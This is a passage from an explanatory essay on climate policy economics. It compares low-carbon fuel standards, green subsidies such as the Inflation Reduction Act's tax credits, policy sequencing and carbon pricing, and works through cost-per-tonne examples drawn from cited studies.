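where λ is the credit price, β is the fuel's emissions per unit of energy, and σ is the standard. The extra term is a tax on any fuel dirtier than the standard and a subsidy for any fuel that is cleaner. Ethanol, which in their main estimates emits about three-quarters as much as petrol, therefore gets a subsidy, even though each gallon adds CO2. An efficient policy would tax both fuels, and petrol more heavily.

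Suppose a country uses 98 units of petrol, which emit 1 tonne each, and 2 units of ethanol, which emit 0.75 tonnes each. Total emissions are 99.5 tonnes, or 0.995 tonnes per unit. To meet a standard of 0.99 tonnes per unit, ethanol has to make up 4% of the fuel. Refiners could sell as much petrol as before and raise ethanol to 4.1 units, which would increase emissions to about 101 tonnes. Or they could leave ethanol at 2 units and cut petrol to 48, which would halve emissions. In practice they would do some of each, depending on how readily supply and demand for each fuel respond to price.

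Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard in the 2005 US fuel market under a wide range of assumptions. Emissions rose in only one case, by 0.1%. In that case, the standard required only a 1% cut in emissions per unit, and the simulation assumed that ethanol supply responded strongly to price while petrol supply did not. A 10% standard reduced emissions by 12% under the same assumptions and by as much as 45% under others. They conclude that an increase is unlikely, so anyone who cites them as proof that standards raise emissions is overstating the result.

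Their stronger finding is that the standard was an expensive way to cut emissions. In their two main scenarios, the 10% standard cost $307 and $2,272 for each tonne avoided, while a policy that charged for all the carbon in both fuels achieved the same cuts for $60 and $868. The standard pushed ethanol from 2% of the fuel supply to about 40%, whereas the cheaper policy got most of its cuts from people using less fuel. Yet drivers paid less at the pump under the standard. In the less costly scenario, they paid $2.87 a gallon, compared with $3.52 under the carbon charge.

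A regulator could remove the subsidy by comparing a firm's emissions with the amount of energy it sold in a past year. Selling more ethanol would then earn no credits, and the standard would work like a cap with tradable allowances. It would also raise fuel prices as much as a cap does.

Burtraw replies that California's fuel standard turned out differently from the simulations, which had only two fuels, each with a fixed emission rate. Officials had expected hydrogen and ethanol from woody plants to benefit most, but renewable diesel, biodiesel and electricity did much better. By the state's estimate, emissions per unit of ethanol have fallen by a third since the standard began, and those of biodiesel by 41% over a decade. Burtraw attributes these improvements to the standard's high credit price. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because producers may have had other reasons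 to save energy, but a model with fixed emission rates leaves out all of it.

### Uneven rules

Governments write most standards for one sector at a time, so the last tonne cut costs more in some sectors than in others. This wastes money in the same way as ordering two firms with different costs to make equal cuts. Aldy and colleagues cite a comparison of US nitrogen oxide rules in which the last unit cut cost twice as much at power plants as it did for cars. Stricter rules for cars and looser ones for power plants would have achieved the same reduction for less money. Van den Bergh and Botzen add that sector rules encourage lobbying and that emissions can move from strictly regulated sectors to others.

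Rosenbloom and colleagues reply that sectors differ in ways a uniform price can't handle. Pricing works well for power stations, which are large and can't easily relocate, but less well for millions of farms with different soils and climates, whose customers have strong food preferences. Rosenbloom and colleagues would accept higher costs per tonne in return for faster and more certain cuts. Carbon prices aren't uniform in practice either, because heavy industry often wins exemptions. Regulators can also keep standards and reduce the extra cost by letting firms in several sectors trade credits with one another.

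Standards are often stricter for new plants than for old ones, partly because designing new equipment to meet a rule costs less than rebuilding old equipment. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 took this approach to local air pollution. Stricter rules for new plants can keep old ones running. Suppose a new gas plant could supply power for $33 per MWh, including the cost of building it, and so replace a coal plant that costs $35 per MWh to run. If a rule makes new plants capture their CO2, and this raises the gas plant's cost to $48, nobody will build it. The coal plant will go on emitting 1.0 tonne per MWh, when even a gas plant without capture would emit 0.4. Under the tradable standard described above, which covers both plants, coal would cost $55 per MWh and gas without capture $29, so the gas plant would replace the coal plant.

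Defenders of standards would extend the rules to old plants or set a date for closing them. Rosenbloom and colleagues favour phase-outs because harmful technologies can otherwise survive for decades. But a closing date threatens a plant's owners at least as directly as a carbon price does. Driesen and Mehling note that one critic of pricing recommends phasing out coal plants, which seems likely to provoke the same opposition that has kept carbon prices low.

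## The case for green industrial policy

Carbon prices, strict standards and closure deadlines all impose costs on existing companies, which then oppose these policies. Advocates of green industrial policy prefer to start by paying new companies to grow. They make an economic argument about how technologies get cheaper, a political one about who will support the next climate law, and a strategic one about factories, jobs and China. A subsidy that serves one of these aims can work against another.

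### Learning that rivals can use

The economic argument starts from learning spillovers, which remain even when the carbon price is right. Suppose a battery maker would lose $10 million on an early batch of a new design, even with the extra sales that a correct carbon price brings. The experience would lower later production costs by $30 million across the industry, but the company would keep only $6 million of that, because its rivals can hire its engineers, buy from the same machine makers and take its batteries apart. The company would lose $4 million overall, so it wouldn't make the batch, and society would miss out on a net gain of $20 million. A payment of slightly more than $4 million would make the batch worth producing. A higher carbon price might too, but it would charge every other emitter more than the cost of the damage its emissions do.

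In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate that each doubling of production experience lowers the cost of electric car batteries by 9.2%, after allowing for general technical progress, economies of scale and input prices. A battery that cost $100 would cost about $75 after three doublings. Battery suppliers capture only a minor share of the benefit of this learning, so Barwick and colleagues conclude that subsidies for car buyers improve social welfare. According to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, subsidies alone raise global electric car sales by 29.9% in their model, and subsidies and learning together raise them by 170%. Some of the 170% increase comes from learning that would have happened without subsidies.

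Solar power had a similar start. Germany offered a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price above the market rate for renewable power, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve German buyers. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, think German politicians probably didn't foresee who would build the panels. They cite an estimate that solar subsidies raised demand by 78% between 2010 and 2015, and that innovation induced by the subsidies accounted for over half of the increase. A carbon price would probably have done much less for solar panels at the time, because it favours whichever clean option is already cheapest.

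Yet Driesen and Popp don't think learning justifies all the government spending it has been used to defend. They report that most research finds the United States could have achieved the same results more cheaply by subsidizing equipment installation less, funding more research and making more use of pricing. Early subsidies can also entrench an inferior version of a technology.

### A model of where scientists work

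*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the best-known formal model of the argument for research subsidies. The model's economy uses clean and dirty inputs, which roughly represent non-fossil and fossil energy. In each period, scientists choose to improve whichever input would earn them more from a successful invention.

An invention usually earns more in the more advanced technology, because it builds on earlier advances, and in the bigger market, because more customers will buy the improved machine. Energy prices have the opposite effect, because the less advanced technology produces less energy, which sells at a higher price. If clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, this price difference is too small to matter much. Dirty energy starts out ahead, so scientists keep improving it, its lead grows, and emissions rise until they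 cause an environmental disaster.

A government can prevent this by paying scientists to work on clean energy. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, inventors earn more from it than from dirty technology even without subsidies, so the government can stop paying. Waiting makes the switch harder because dirty technology keeps improving. In one simulation, a ten-year delay does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

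A carbon tax would also discourage dirty research, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines the tax with a research subsidy. The tax accounts for the damage from today's emissions, and the subsidy accounts for the knowledge that later inventors will use. Without the subsidy, the tax has to be high enough to redirect research as well, which cuts production and consumption more than today's damage warrants. In one case the tax must start 40 times higher without the subsidy, although the combined policy in that case needs only a very low tax.

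These results depend heavily on how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy. If a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy increases the ratio of clean to dirty energy by about 10%, clean energy reaches 90% of production within 30 years. If the ratio increases by only 3%, reaching 90% takes more than a century, even when all research switches to clean energy immediately. If the economy can't use one kind of energy without the other, a research subsidy fails, and only an end to economic growth avoids disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues didn't estimate the true figure, but they expected it to be high, provided that people could store and transport clean power efficiently.

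Patent records support the assumption that past research shapes later research. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* describes car industry patents from 80 countries. Companies that had worked on combustion engines tended to keep doing so, although higher fuel prices led to more clean inventions, as the model predicts.

The model justifies paying for research alongside a carbon tax, but not for wind farms of an established design, which is closer to what the IRA did. Subsidies for those are justified only if producers learn by making more of them, as with batteries, or if there is a problem with finance. Wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and almost nothing to run, so high interest rates make their power much more expensive. *Beyond externalities* (Lonergan, Grubb and Wedl, 2025) points out that their income also swings with the price of gas, which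 often sets the price of electricity. A carbon price doesn't steady that income. Britain instead guarantees wind farms a fixed price, and the paper cites an estimate that this saved about £2 billion a year on offshore wind, largely through cheaper finance.

### Carrots that buy sticks

The political argument for green industrial policy is that it gives companies a reason to organise in support of climate policy. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) observe in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* that a carbon price takes money from a few large companies that have lobbyists and know exactly what they stand to lose. The public gains, but each person gains too little to campaign for it. A subsidy reverses this pattern, because a few wind companies and their investors gain a lot while millions of taxpayers each lose a little. As those companies grow, they acquire workers, suppliers and political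 influence, and they have a reason to support stricter rules for their fossil fuel competitors.

Driesen and Popp give the paper's main evidence. Of the 54 jurisdictions with a carbon price in 2013, 35 had first adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable energy requirement. California followed this order, whereas the US Congress attempted cap-and-trade without much federal renewable policy in place and failed. But a renewable energy requirement is a standard, so the count isn't purely about subsidies. The order also doesn't prove that the earlier policy caused the later one. A government with environmentally minded voters might well pass the easy law first and the hard one later, even if the first didn't build support for the second. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* also cautions that green industrial policy doesn't necessarily lead to a carbon price.

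Subsidies can win over old opponents as well as create new allies. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes carmakers and heavy manufacturers, long part of the fossil fuel coalition, that accept climate goals in return for public money to rebuild their factories. Jane Flegal, a former White House climate official, argues in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute that subsidies can also make stricter regulation easier to justify legally. US regulators have to weigh what a rule would cost companies. If a tax credit already pays for much of the equipment, the rule costs companies less and regulators can make it stricter.

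However, the new allies may only want more of what they already get. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) found that support for renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points in places where the IRA paid larger credits, but support for carbon regulation didn't rise comparably. Companies with enough influence to push for a carbon price could also push to keep their subsidies indefinitely. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) warns that subsidised companies may capture excessive profits, and that countries may get locked into the technologies they first supported.

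### Factories, jobs and China

For years, American opponents of a carbon price argued that it would drive factories to China. The policy analyst Todd Tucker, quoted in *Is Industrial Policy Undermining the Fight against Climate Change?*, argues that China later had the opposite effect on US policy. When China set out to lead in clean technology, politicians who cared little about emissions began to worry about who would make batteries. Flegal makes a related argument about supply chains, which broke down during the COVID pandemic. A country that buys most of its energy equipment from a single rival risks similar disruption or deliberate pressure.

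China's experience shows that green industrial policy can work. Its electric car subsidies came with domestic content rules, and Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* reports that these rules pushed the battery makers BYD and CATL to expand quickly. As they gained experience, their costs fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung. But Barwick and colleagues find that China's consumers and foreign suppliers bore the cost, and that the rule would have harmed China if the government had introduced it five years later. Countries that copy the policy now may therefore harm themselves.

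*Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that local content requirements in North America quadruple the expansion of battery cell factories that buyer subsidies bring about. The requirements also raise car prices and lead fewer buyers to claim the subsidy, which cancels more than half of the increase in electric car sales. That trade-off may be acceptable to someone worried about dependence on China, but the requirements make little sense as a way to cut emissions. Flegal replies that good wages and domestic manufacturing add only modestly to costs, but the analysis she cites covers wind and solar power, and batteries may well be different.

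She also points to more than $200 billion that companies had committed to American clean energy, battery and electric car projects. *Is Industrial Policy Undermining the Fight against Climate Change?* asks whether the new factories will ever sell their products at a profit. Factories that can't will close or need permanent support. Some of their workers would have had jobs elsewhere, so counting all the jobs in a subsidised industry overstates the gain.

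Driesen and Popp see one advantage in this rivalry. Countries feel pressure to match a competitor's subsidies for clean industry, whereas they gain by not matching its carbon price. After Congress passed the IRA, Canada announced subsidies of its own and the European Union made it easier for member states to offer them. But poorer countries can't afford to join in, and each round of domestic content rules makes equipment more expensive for everyone.

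### How the Inflation Reduction Act worked

The IRA's tax credits reduced a company's or household's tax bill dollar for dollar. The law let both wind and solar developers choose between the existing production credit, by then worth about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the 30% investment credit. These rates applied to projects that paid the prevailing local wage and employed apprentices. Large projects that did neither got a fifth as much.

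Developers could earn further bonuses for using American-made components and for building in an "energy community", such as an area with fossil fuel jobs and high unemployment. Each bonus added 10 percentage points to the investment credit or 10% to the production credit. A solar farm that cost $100 million could earn an investment credit of $30 million, or $50 million with both bonuses.

Under the Inflation Reduction Act, car buyers could get up to $7,500 for a new electric vehicle and $4,000 for a used one, with limits on income and, for new cars, on where the parts came from. Manufacturers could claim tax credits for making solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and critical minerals in the United States, and could apply for loans and grants to build or convert car factories. Other credits covered home heat pumps, carbon capture and hydrogen. The law's only carbon price was a charge on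 excess methane from oil and gas operations.

A tax credit is worth little to a company that owes no tax, and new developers often owe none. Before 2022 they usually had to bring in a bank as a partner to use the credit, and the bank took a share of the benefit. The IRA let companies sell most credits for cash to any unrelated firm with a tax bill. It also let cities, cooperatives and other bodies that pay no income tax claim the money directly from the government.

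The White House forecast about $370 billion in climate spending, but most of the credits had no overall limit and were open to anyone who met the conditions, so the total would depend on how much was claimed. Balkir cites ten-year estimates of $391 billion to $1.2 trillion for the production and investment credits. The Cato Institute's *Budgetary Cost of the Inflation Reduction Act's Energy Subsidies* later estimated that the law's energy subsidies would cost between $936 billion and $1.97 trillion over the following ten years. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposed the law, and its figures cover a later decade than the original forecast, but others also expected a much higher cost. Higher spending also means more clean energy, which is partly why Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram (2023), in *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*, judged the law cost-effective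 even at the high end of their estimates.

### Why Congress chose tax credits

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. In 2022 the Democrats had 50 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill on taxes and spending, and the IRA became law with no Republican votes.

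Under reconciliation's Byrd rule, senators can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. An order to power companies to generate 80% of their electricity from clean sources would fail that test, because its purpose is to change how companies operate. In 2021 Democrats tried to get around the rule by turning a clean electricity standard into payments to utilities that added clean power fast enough and charges on those that didn't. The plan failed because it needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, who opposed it.

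A carbon tax would have easily satisfied the Byrd rule because it raises revenue, but it needed the support of all 50 Senate Democrats, including Manchin, and didn't have it. Tax credits met the rule and had the senators' support, and wind and solar developers already knew how to use them. The Supreme Court had also made regulation harder in June 2022, when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use its power plant rules to push utilities from coal to cleaner sources. The choice of credits that year reflected Senate procedure and one senator's position as much as the merits of subsidies. The same procedure later let a Republican majority cut the credits back.

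### What a tonne costs

The main weakness of a subsidy is that it also pays people for things they would have done anyway. Suppose a government pays wind farms $30 per MWh, about the value of the IRA's production credit with one bonus, and each MWh replaces fossil power that would have emitted half a tonne of CO2. If every wind farm existed only because of the subsidy, the treasury would pay $60 for each tonne avoided.

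Now suppose only 40% of the wind power is additional, meaning it wouldn't exist without the subsidy. The treasury still pays $3,000 for every 100 MWh, but only 40 MWh replace fossil power that would otherwise have run. Those 40 MWh avoid 20 tonnes, so each tonne costs the treasury $150.

The cost to society is much lower. Of the $3,000, $1,800 goes to wind farms that would have operated anyway. This moves money from taxpayers to the owners without using any extra steel or labour. The other $1,200 goes to the additional wind farms. Some of these needed almost the full $30 per MWh to break even, and others needed hardly anything. If they needed $15 on average, their power cost society $600 more than the power it replaced, or $30 per tonne avoided, and the remaining $600 is profit.

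Raising the money through other taxes also has a cost. If each dollar of revenue costs the economy an extra 25 cents, raising $3,000 adds $750, or $37.50 per tonne. This brings the total cost to society to $67.50 per tonne, less than half of what the treasury pays. More than half of that total is the cost of raising revenue, mostly for payments that did not change what recipients did.

The additional share is hard to measure because nobody can observe what companies would have built without the subsidy. Bistline and Watten (2024), in *Inframarginal Investments with Clean Energy Subsidies*, estimate that between 28% and 72% of investment in clean power would have happened without the IRA's credits. In the example, that range gives a treasury cost of $83 to $214 per tonne. They also expect the federal credits to add nothing in states with a binding renewable energy requirement, because suppliers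 there have to buy the power anyway. In those states, the credits only move part of the bill from electricity customers to federal taxpayers. For electric cars, they cite studies in which 40% to 77% of the credits went to people who would have bought one regardless.

Balkir compared energy communities with similar fossil fuel areas that didn't qualify for the bonus. The energy communities gained 33% more renewable capacity. After he removed projects that developers had already planned, the difference was 11%. The effect is still real, but it concerns only the bonus, and some of the planned projects might have fallen through without the bonus.

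### Polluters who pay nothing

Even when all of the subsidised power is additional, it may replace gas power instead of dirtier coal power. Suppose a coal plant costs $35 per MWh to run and a gas plant $38. When a new wind farm opens, the gas plant cuts back first because it is more expensive, and each MWh of wind avoids only 0.4 tonnes of CO2. With a carbon price of $40 a tonne, coal would cost $75 and gas $54, so the coal plant would cut back first and each MWh of wind would avoid one tonne. The subsidy does not change the cost difference between coal and gas. Sallee (2024), in *The Trouble with Green Subsidies*, counts this among the main reasons subsidies miss cheap ways to cut emissions.

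A government could in theory pay more for clean power where it replaces dirtier fuel. Sallee cites an official estimate that an extra unit of renewable power avoids twice as much CO2 in New England as in California, yet the federal credit was the same in both places. To set the right rates, officials would need to know what each subsidised product replaces. *Which Green Technology to Subsidize?* (2026) finds, for example, that in South Korea, subsidies for hybrid cars currently cut emissions more than subsidies for battery cars do, because hybrids, though less clean, draw more buyers away from the most polluting cars.

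Subsidies can also increase total energy use through rebound. Between 2009 and 2012, Mexico paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Driesen and Popp cite a study of 25 million homes in which new refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8%, while new air conditioners increased it because families ran them more in the summer heat.

Subsidies for clean power lower electricity prices, so people use more electricity, but this normally offsets only part of the cut in emissions. If a subsidy adds 10 MWh of wind power and customers respond to lower prices by using 4 MWh more, fossil generation still falls by 6 MWh. *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies* finds that emissions can rise under some commonly used assumptions, namely that clean energy is a poor substitute for dirty energy and that demand responds strongly to price. For example, cheap solar power might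 attract a factory that runs on gas-fired electricity at night. Better batteries would make that outcome less likely, and a carbon price would make the gas-fired electricity more expensive for the factory.

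## The case for subsidies first and carbon prices later

Some researchers think carbon prices, standards and subsidies do different jobs and that their order matters, although advocates of each often argue as if a government had to pick one. A carbon price makes coal more expensive, which subsidies don't do, but it is hard to pass. Under policy sequencing, a government therefore starts with subsidies, which build clean industries, and introduces a carbon price later, when clean technology is cheaper and those industries can lobby for it.

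In 2017, Meckling and colleagues described how subsidies came before carbon prices in California and the European Union. *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Sequencing of Climate Policy*, a 2022 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, went further and defended the IRA's lack of a carbon price on the grounds that subsidies appear to be "a necessary precondition" for one.

### Carbon pricing usually came last

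Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for this order in 15 large emitters that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted each country's climate policies into eight types, including regulation, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing. For each pair of types, they checked which the country had tended to use first across six sectors, then built the full order from these comparisons. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries. If the order were random, it would come last in about two.

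Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got their carbon price from the EU trading system, so the 15 countries did not make 15 separate decisions. Still, the pattern is strong. When countries adopted a carbon price, they had already used an average of 29.5 of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector. Countries without one had used an average of 19.7 in 2015, the average year of adoption. Adopters with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

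None of this proves that the early policies caused the later ones. A government may subsidise clean technology because it already plans a carbon price. Some countries may adopt more climate policies of every kind because they are richer or better governed. When Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for such differences, the link between earlier policies and carbon pricing weakened, and they don't claim it is necessarily causal. Carbon pricing may come last because it is the hardest policy to pass. Even Wedl and Lonergan (2025), who favour sequencing in *Beyond the Fixation on Carbon Pricing*, say governments have tended to follow this order out of political necessity rather than as a strategy.

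The study can't show that earlier policies are necessary either. It leaves out pioneers such as Finland, Sweden and Norway because it lacks complete data on them, and these are the countries most likely to have priced carbon before they had many other climate policies. Earlier policies also aren't sufficient, since several of the world's largest emitters had used a similar range of them by 2020 and still had no national carbon price. Regulation was usually among the first policies a country adopted, while the position of subsidies varied more, so the evidence that carbon prices come late is much better than the evidence that subsidies come first.

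### What the delay costs

Luo, Peng and colleagues estimated how much harder the later stage becomes if a country begins with subsidies (*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, 2026). The team included Jonas Meckling, who helped develop the coalition argument for subsidies, and Jessica Green, a critic of carbon pricing. They compared five stylised pathways using GCAM-USA, a model that balances energy supply and demand state by state in five-year steps. *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026) gives their dates.

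| Pathway | Subsidies | Carbon price | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | None | 2025 to 2050 | Baseline |
| Subsidies only | 2020 to 2050 | None | None, but emissions stay too high |
| Subsidies, quick switch | 2020 to 2030 | 2035 to 2050 | 11% above baseline |
| Subsidies, slow switch | 2020 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | Up to 40% above baseline |
| Intermittent subsidies, slow switch | 2020, then 2030 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | 67% above baseline |

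Subsidies cut emissions a lot at first. Peng finds in *What About Emissions?* that steady subsidies cut CO2 from the US energy system by 32% between 2015 and 2030, and intermittent ones by 24%. After that, each extra dollar achieves less because clean technology is already cheap. Oil and gas use stays high in much of the economy because nothing makes those fuels more expensive. In the main scenarios, subsidies alone don't come close to eliminating emissions by 2050.

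The pathways that switch to a carbon price must keep cumulative emissions the same as on the price-only path, which cuts emissions by 80% by 2050. The price therefore has to make up for any cuts the subsidies fail to make early, and in fewer years. If the price-only path needed $200 a tonne in 2050, the quick switch would need $222, the slow switch up to $280, and the slow switch with intermittent subsidies $334. The slow switch also relies much more on removing CO2 from the air, with technologies that hardly exist at scale today. Peng thinks a government facing the highest of these prices would more likely settle for a weaker target.

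An 11% higher carbon price in 2050 seems modest for a ten-year delay, and the increase would be smaller if subsidies speed up innovation more than the main scenarios assume. But a pathway's total cost also depends on what taxpayers spend on subsidies and what firms save by not paying a carbon price in the meantime. On the slow path, the price would also rise from zero in 2040 to as much as $280 a tonne in 2050, giving businesses far less time to adjust than if it had climbed since 2025.

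The model never uses subsidies and a carbon price at the same time, though many governments do. It also leaves out jobs and energy security, which are often the reasons governments give for subsidies. Its biggest omission is politics, because the researchers simply set the carbon price to begin in 2035 or 2045. The main question about sequencing is whether ten years of subsidies would make Congress more willing to pass a carbon price, and the model doesn't cover it. An 11% higher price would be well worth accepting if subsidies doubled the chance of getting one, but the delay would have no political benefit if they left that chance unchanged. Peng describes building these political effects into the model as the next frontier.

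In the model, subsidies enlarge clean industries but don't shrink oil and gas much. The companies with the most to lose from a carbon price would therefore still be there to oppose it, which is a concern for the strategy of introducing subsidies first and carbon prices later.

*Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss voters taken just before the June 2021 referendum on the country's CO2 law. Respondents gave their views on carbon prices of varying design and, separately, on climate policies already in force. Those who thought existing support for low-carbon choices had worked were more favourable to higher carbon prices. People in areas with more charging stations were also more favourable to higher carbon prices on transport. But the experiment did not vary the earlier benefits, so people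 who like climate policy may judge the old subsidies kindly and support a new tax for the same reason. An easy first step could also reduce support for a harder one, if voters conclude that the government has dealt with the problem.

### When the carbon price should start

Supporters of sequencing disagree about when to move on from subsidies. Lonergan and colleagues would decide sector by sector, according to whether people have a good alternative. Power companies can already switch from coal to gas, so a carbon price works immediately in that sector. For drivers, they think the government should first make electric cars affordable and easy to charge. A carbon price can then keep people from going back to petrol and let the government withdraw its subsidies sooner. In industries such as cement, where no radically cleaner process is ready, a carbon price can still encourage small improvements.

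Lonergan and colleagues also want the carbon price to help pay for the subsidies, which is hard to reconcile with introducing it late. They point out that a carbon tax raises little money once people can easily switch to cleaner alternatives. It raises the most when they can't, but by their own argument that is also when it cuts emissions least and causes the most resentment.

Advocates of starting with subsidies use Norway as their main example. Norway exempted electric cars from import taxes and from 25% value-added tax, which gave them lower list prices than their petrol equivalents. By the early 2020s, about 90% of new cars sold there were electric. Britain taxes fuel heavily but has sold far fewer electric cars. This is good evidence that the price of the car matters more to buyers than the price of the fuel. It is weaker evidence for starting with subsidies, because the exemptions were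 valuable only while buyers of petrol cars had to pay the taxes, and because Norway was also one of the first countries to price carbon.

In *Laying Green Groundwork*, a Roosevelt Institute paper, Driscoll (2025) argues that the order of subsidies and carbon prices should depend on what drives a country's economic growth. Household consumption accounted for 55.5% of US growth between 2009 and 2019, compared with 3% in Germany, where exports contributed 59%. American consumption is also unusually carbon-intensive, and Americans drive more than twice as far as people in other rich democracies. A carbon price therefore hits the part of the economy that US policymakers most want to protect, which Driscoll thinks helps explain why the Senate rejected cap-and-trade after 2009. He would restore the IRA in full and price carbon after it has made household consumption cleaner.

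Driscoll doesn't say how clean consumption has to be before the carbon price starts, so a reluctant government could always delay it. Luo and her colleagues' results suggest a deadline of about ten years, but a deadline based on climate targets may arrive before voters have the alternatives Lonergan and Driscoll want them to have.

### If the carbon price never comes

Many economists would use subsidies and carbon prices together from the start. *Second-Best Renewable Subsidies to De-Carbonize the Economy* (Rezai and van der Ploeg 2016) models the world economy and finds that the best policy combines a large early subsidy for renewable energy with a carbon tax, much as Acemoglu and colleagues found for research subsidies. Under that policy, warming in the model peaks at 2.1°C.

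Rezai and van der Ploeg also modelled a world in which governments never manage to tax carbon. If a government can commit its successors to a subsidy higher than learning alone would justify, warming peaks at 2.3°C, almost as low as with both policies. But later governments have a reason to break the promise and cut the subsidy. If everyone expects this, the subsidy is smaller from the start and warming reaches 3.5°C, compared with 5.1°C under no policy. Subsidies also lead owners of oil and coal to sell more early, because they expect their reserves to be worth less later. An announced future carbon price could have the same effect.

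Their model has no second stage, so it doesn't test sequencing as its supporters intend it, but it does show what a country risks by starting the sequence and stopping halfway. Governments may stop because of the expense. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) warns that subsidies cost more as clean technology spreads and interest groups grow, and may become hard to afford. In the United States, Congress cut back the IRA's credits after three years, with no carbon price in prospect. Peng calls this an incomplete sequence, not a failure of industrial policy. That is a fair reading of the model, but a plan is risky if it depends on several successive governments sticking to it.

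*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) finds that a carbon price that tightens gradually is less costly than one imposed in full immediately. The gradual price gives companies time to wear out their fossil fuel equipment and build renewable capacity, whereas an immediate price cuts fossil energy use before there is enough clean energy to replace it. Adding renewable subsidies and energy taxes to the immediate price improves welfare by about 2.5 percentage points, but the gradual path is still better. This supports starting with a low carbon price more than it supports starting late. Ten years of subsidies would leave investors unsure whether a carbon price would follow.

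### Subsidies under a cap

A government that reaches the second stage may well keep some of its subsidies, but these may no longer reduce emissions if the carbon price comes from a fixed cap. In the earlier example, firms A and B shared 12 allowances and the price settled at $60. Suppose a subsidised wind farm replaces some of A's output, so that A would emit 6 tonnes instead of 10 before making any cuts. Together the firms need to cut 4 tonnes instead of 8, and the allowance price falls to $30. B cuts 1 tonne instead of 2, and total emissions are still 12 tonnes. Under a $60 tax, the price would have stayed the same and the wind farm would have lowered emissions by 4 tonnes.

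Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another. van Benthem, Perino and Ritz (2025), in *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce Emissions?*, give a formula for how much of a national policy's effect survives in a shared carbon market:

change in total emissions = (1 − L)(1 − W) × change in the country's own emissions.

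L is the share of a country's emissions cut that other countries in the market undo by producing more of the same product, for example by exporting coal power. W is the share of the remaining cut that cheaper allowances undo. W is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a tax. If L is one-third and W is one-half, a country that cuts 100 tonnes reduces total emissions by about 33 tonnes.

Since a 2018 reform, the EU has cancelled some allowances when too many go unused, so its cap isn't completely fixed. Van Benthem and colleagues put W at 0.21 in 2020 and 0.53 in 2025, and assume it returns to 1 by 2030. For German renewable energy subsidies, L is −0.5, because cheap German wind power also displaces fossil power in neighbouring countries. Each tonne these subsidies saved in Germany therefore lowered EU emissions by about 1.2 tonnes in 2020. With the same L, the figure would be 0.7 tonnes in 2025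 and zero from 2030.

Closing coal plants by law has the same problem, and in this case L is positive because imports replace some of the lost power. Each tonne saved by Germany's coal phase-out lowered EU emissions by only 0.36 tonnes at 2020 values. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, recommended following the first coal closures with higher carbon prices in the next decade, so that the closures would have a lasting effect on total emissions.

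A government can preserve the effect of its subsidies by lowering the cap as clean power grows, or by setting a minimum price for allowances. As advocates of sequencing would expect, lawmakers may accept a lower cap more readily when allowances are cheap, but the subsidies reduce emissions only if lawmakers do lower the cap.

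## How much more do standards and subsidies cost?

In textbook economics, a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, followed by standards and then subsidies. For a government that doubts it can pass a carbon price, the size of the cost gaps matters more than the order. It may be worth paying 5% more for a policy that voters accept, but probably not three times as much. Estimates of the gaps for the United States range from small to large, partly because economists have studied different sectors and counted different things as costs.

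### Fuel economy standards and petrol taxes

The evidence for pricing is strongest for cars. A fuel economy standard applies only to new cars, and it saves less fuel than expected because people drive more when each mile costs less. A petrol tax gives every car owner a reason to drive less. Simulations by Holland and colleagues suggested that a low-carbon fuel standard could cost 2.6 to 5 times as much as a carbon price.

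In *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (2024), Hahn, Hendren and colleagues studied 96 US tax and spending policies, and also compared fuel economy standards with a petrol tax. They took the cost of the standards from three earlier studies, including one by the economist Mark Jacobsen (2013). They scaled the standard and the tax so that each produced $1 of environmental benefits, valuing a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 at $193. The costs below use Jacobsen's estimates.

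| Cost per $1 of environmental benefit | Fuel economy standard | Petrol tax |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | $0.26 | $0.14 |
| Drivers | $0.59 | $2.31 |
| Government | $0.14 | −$2.15 (a gain) |
| Everyone together | $0.99 | $0.30 |

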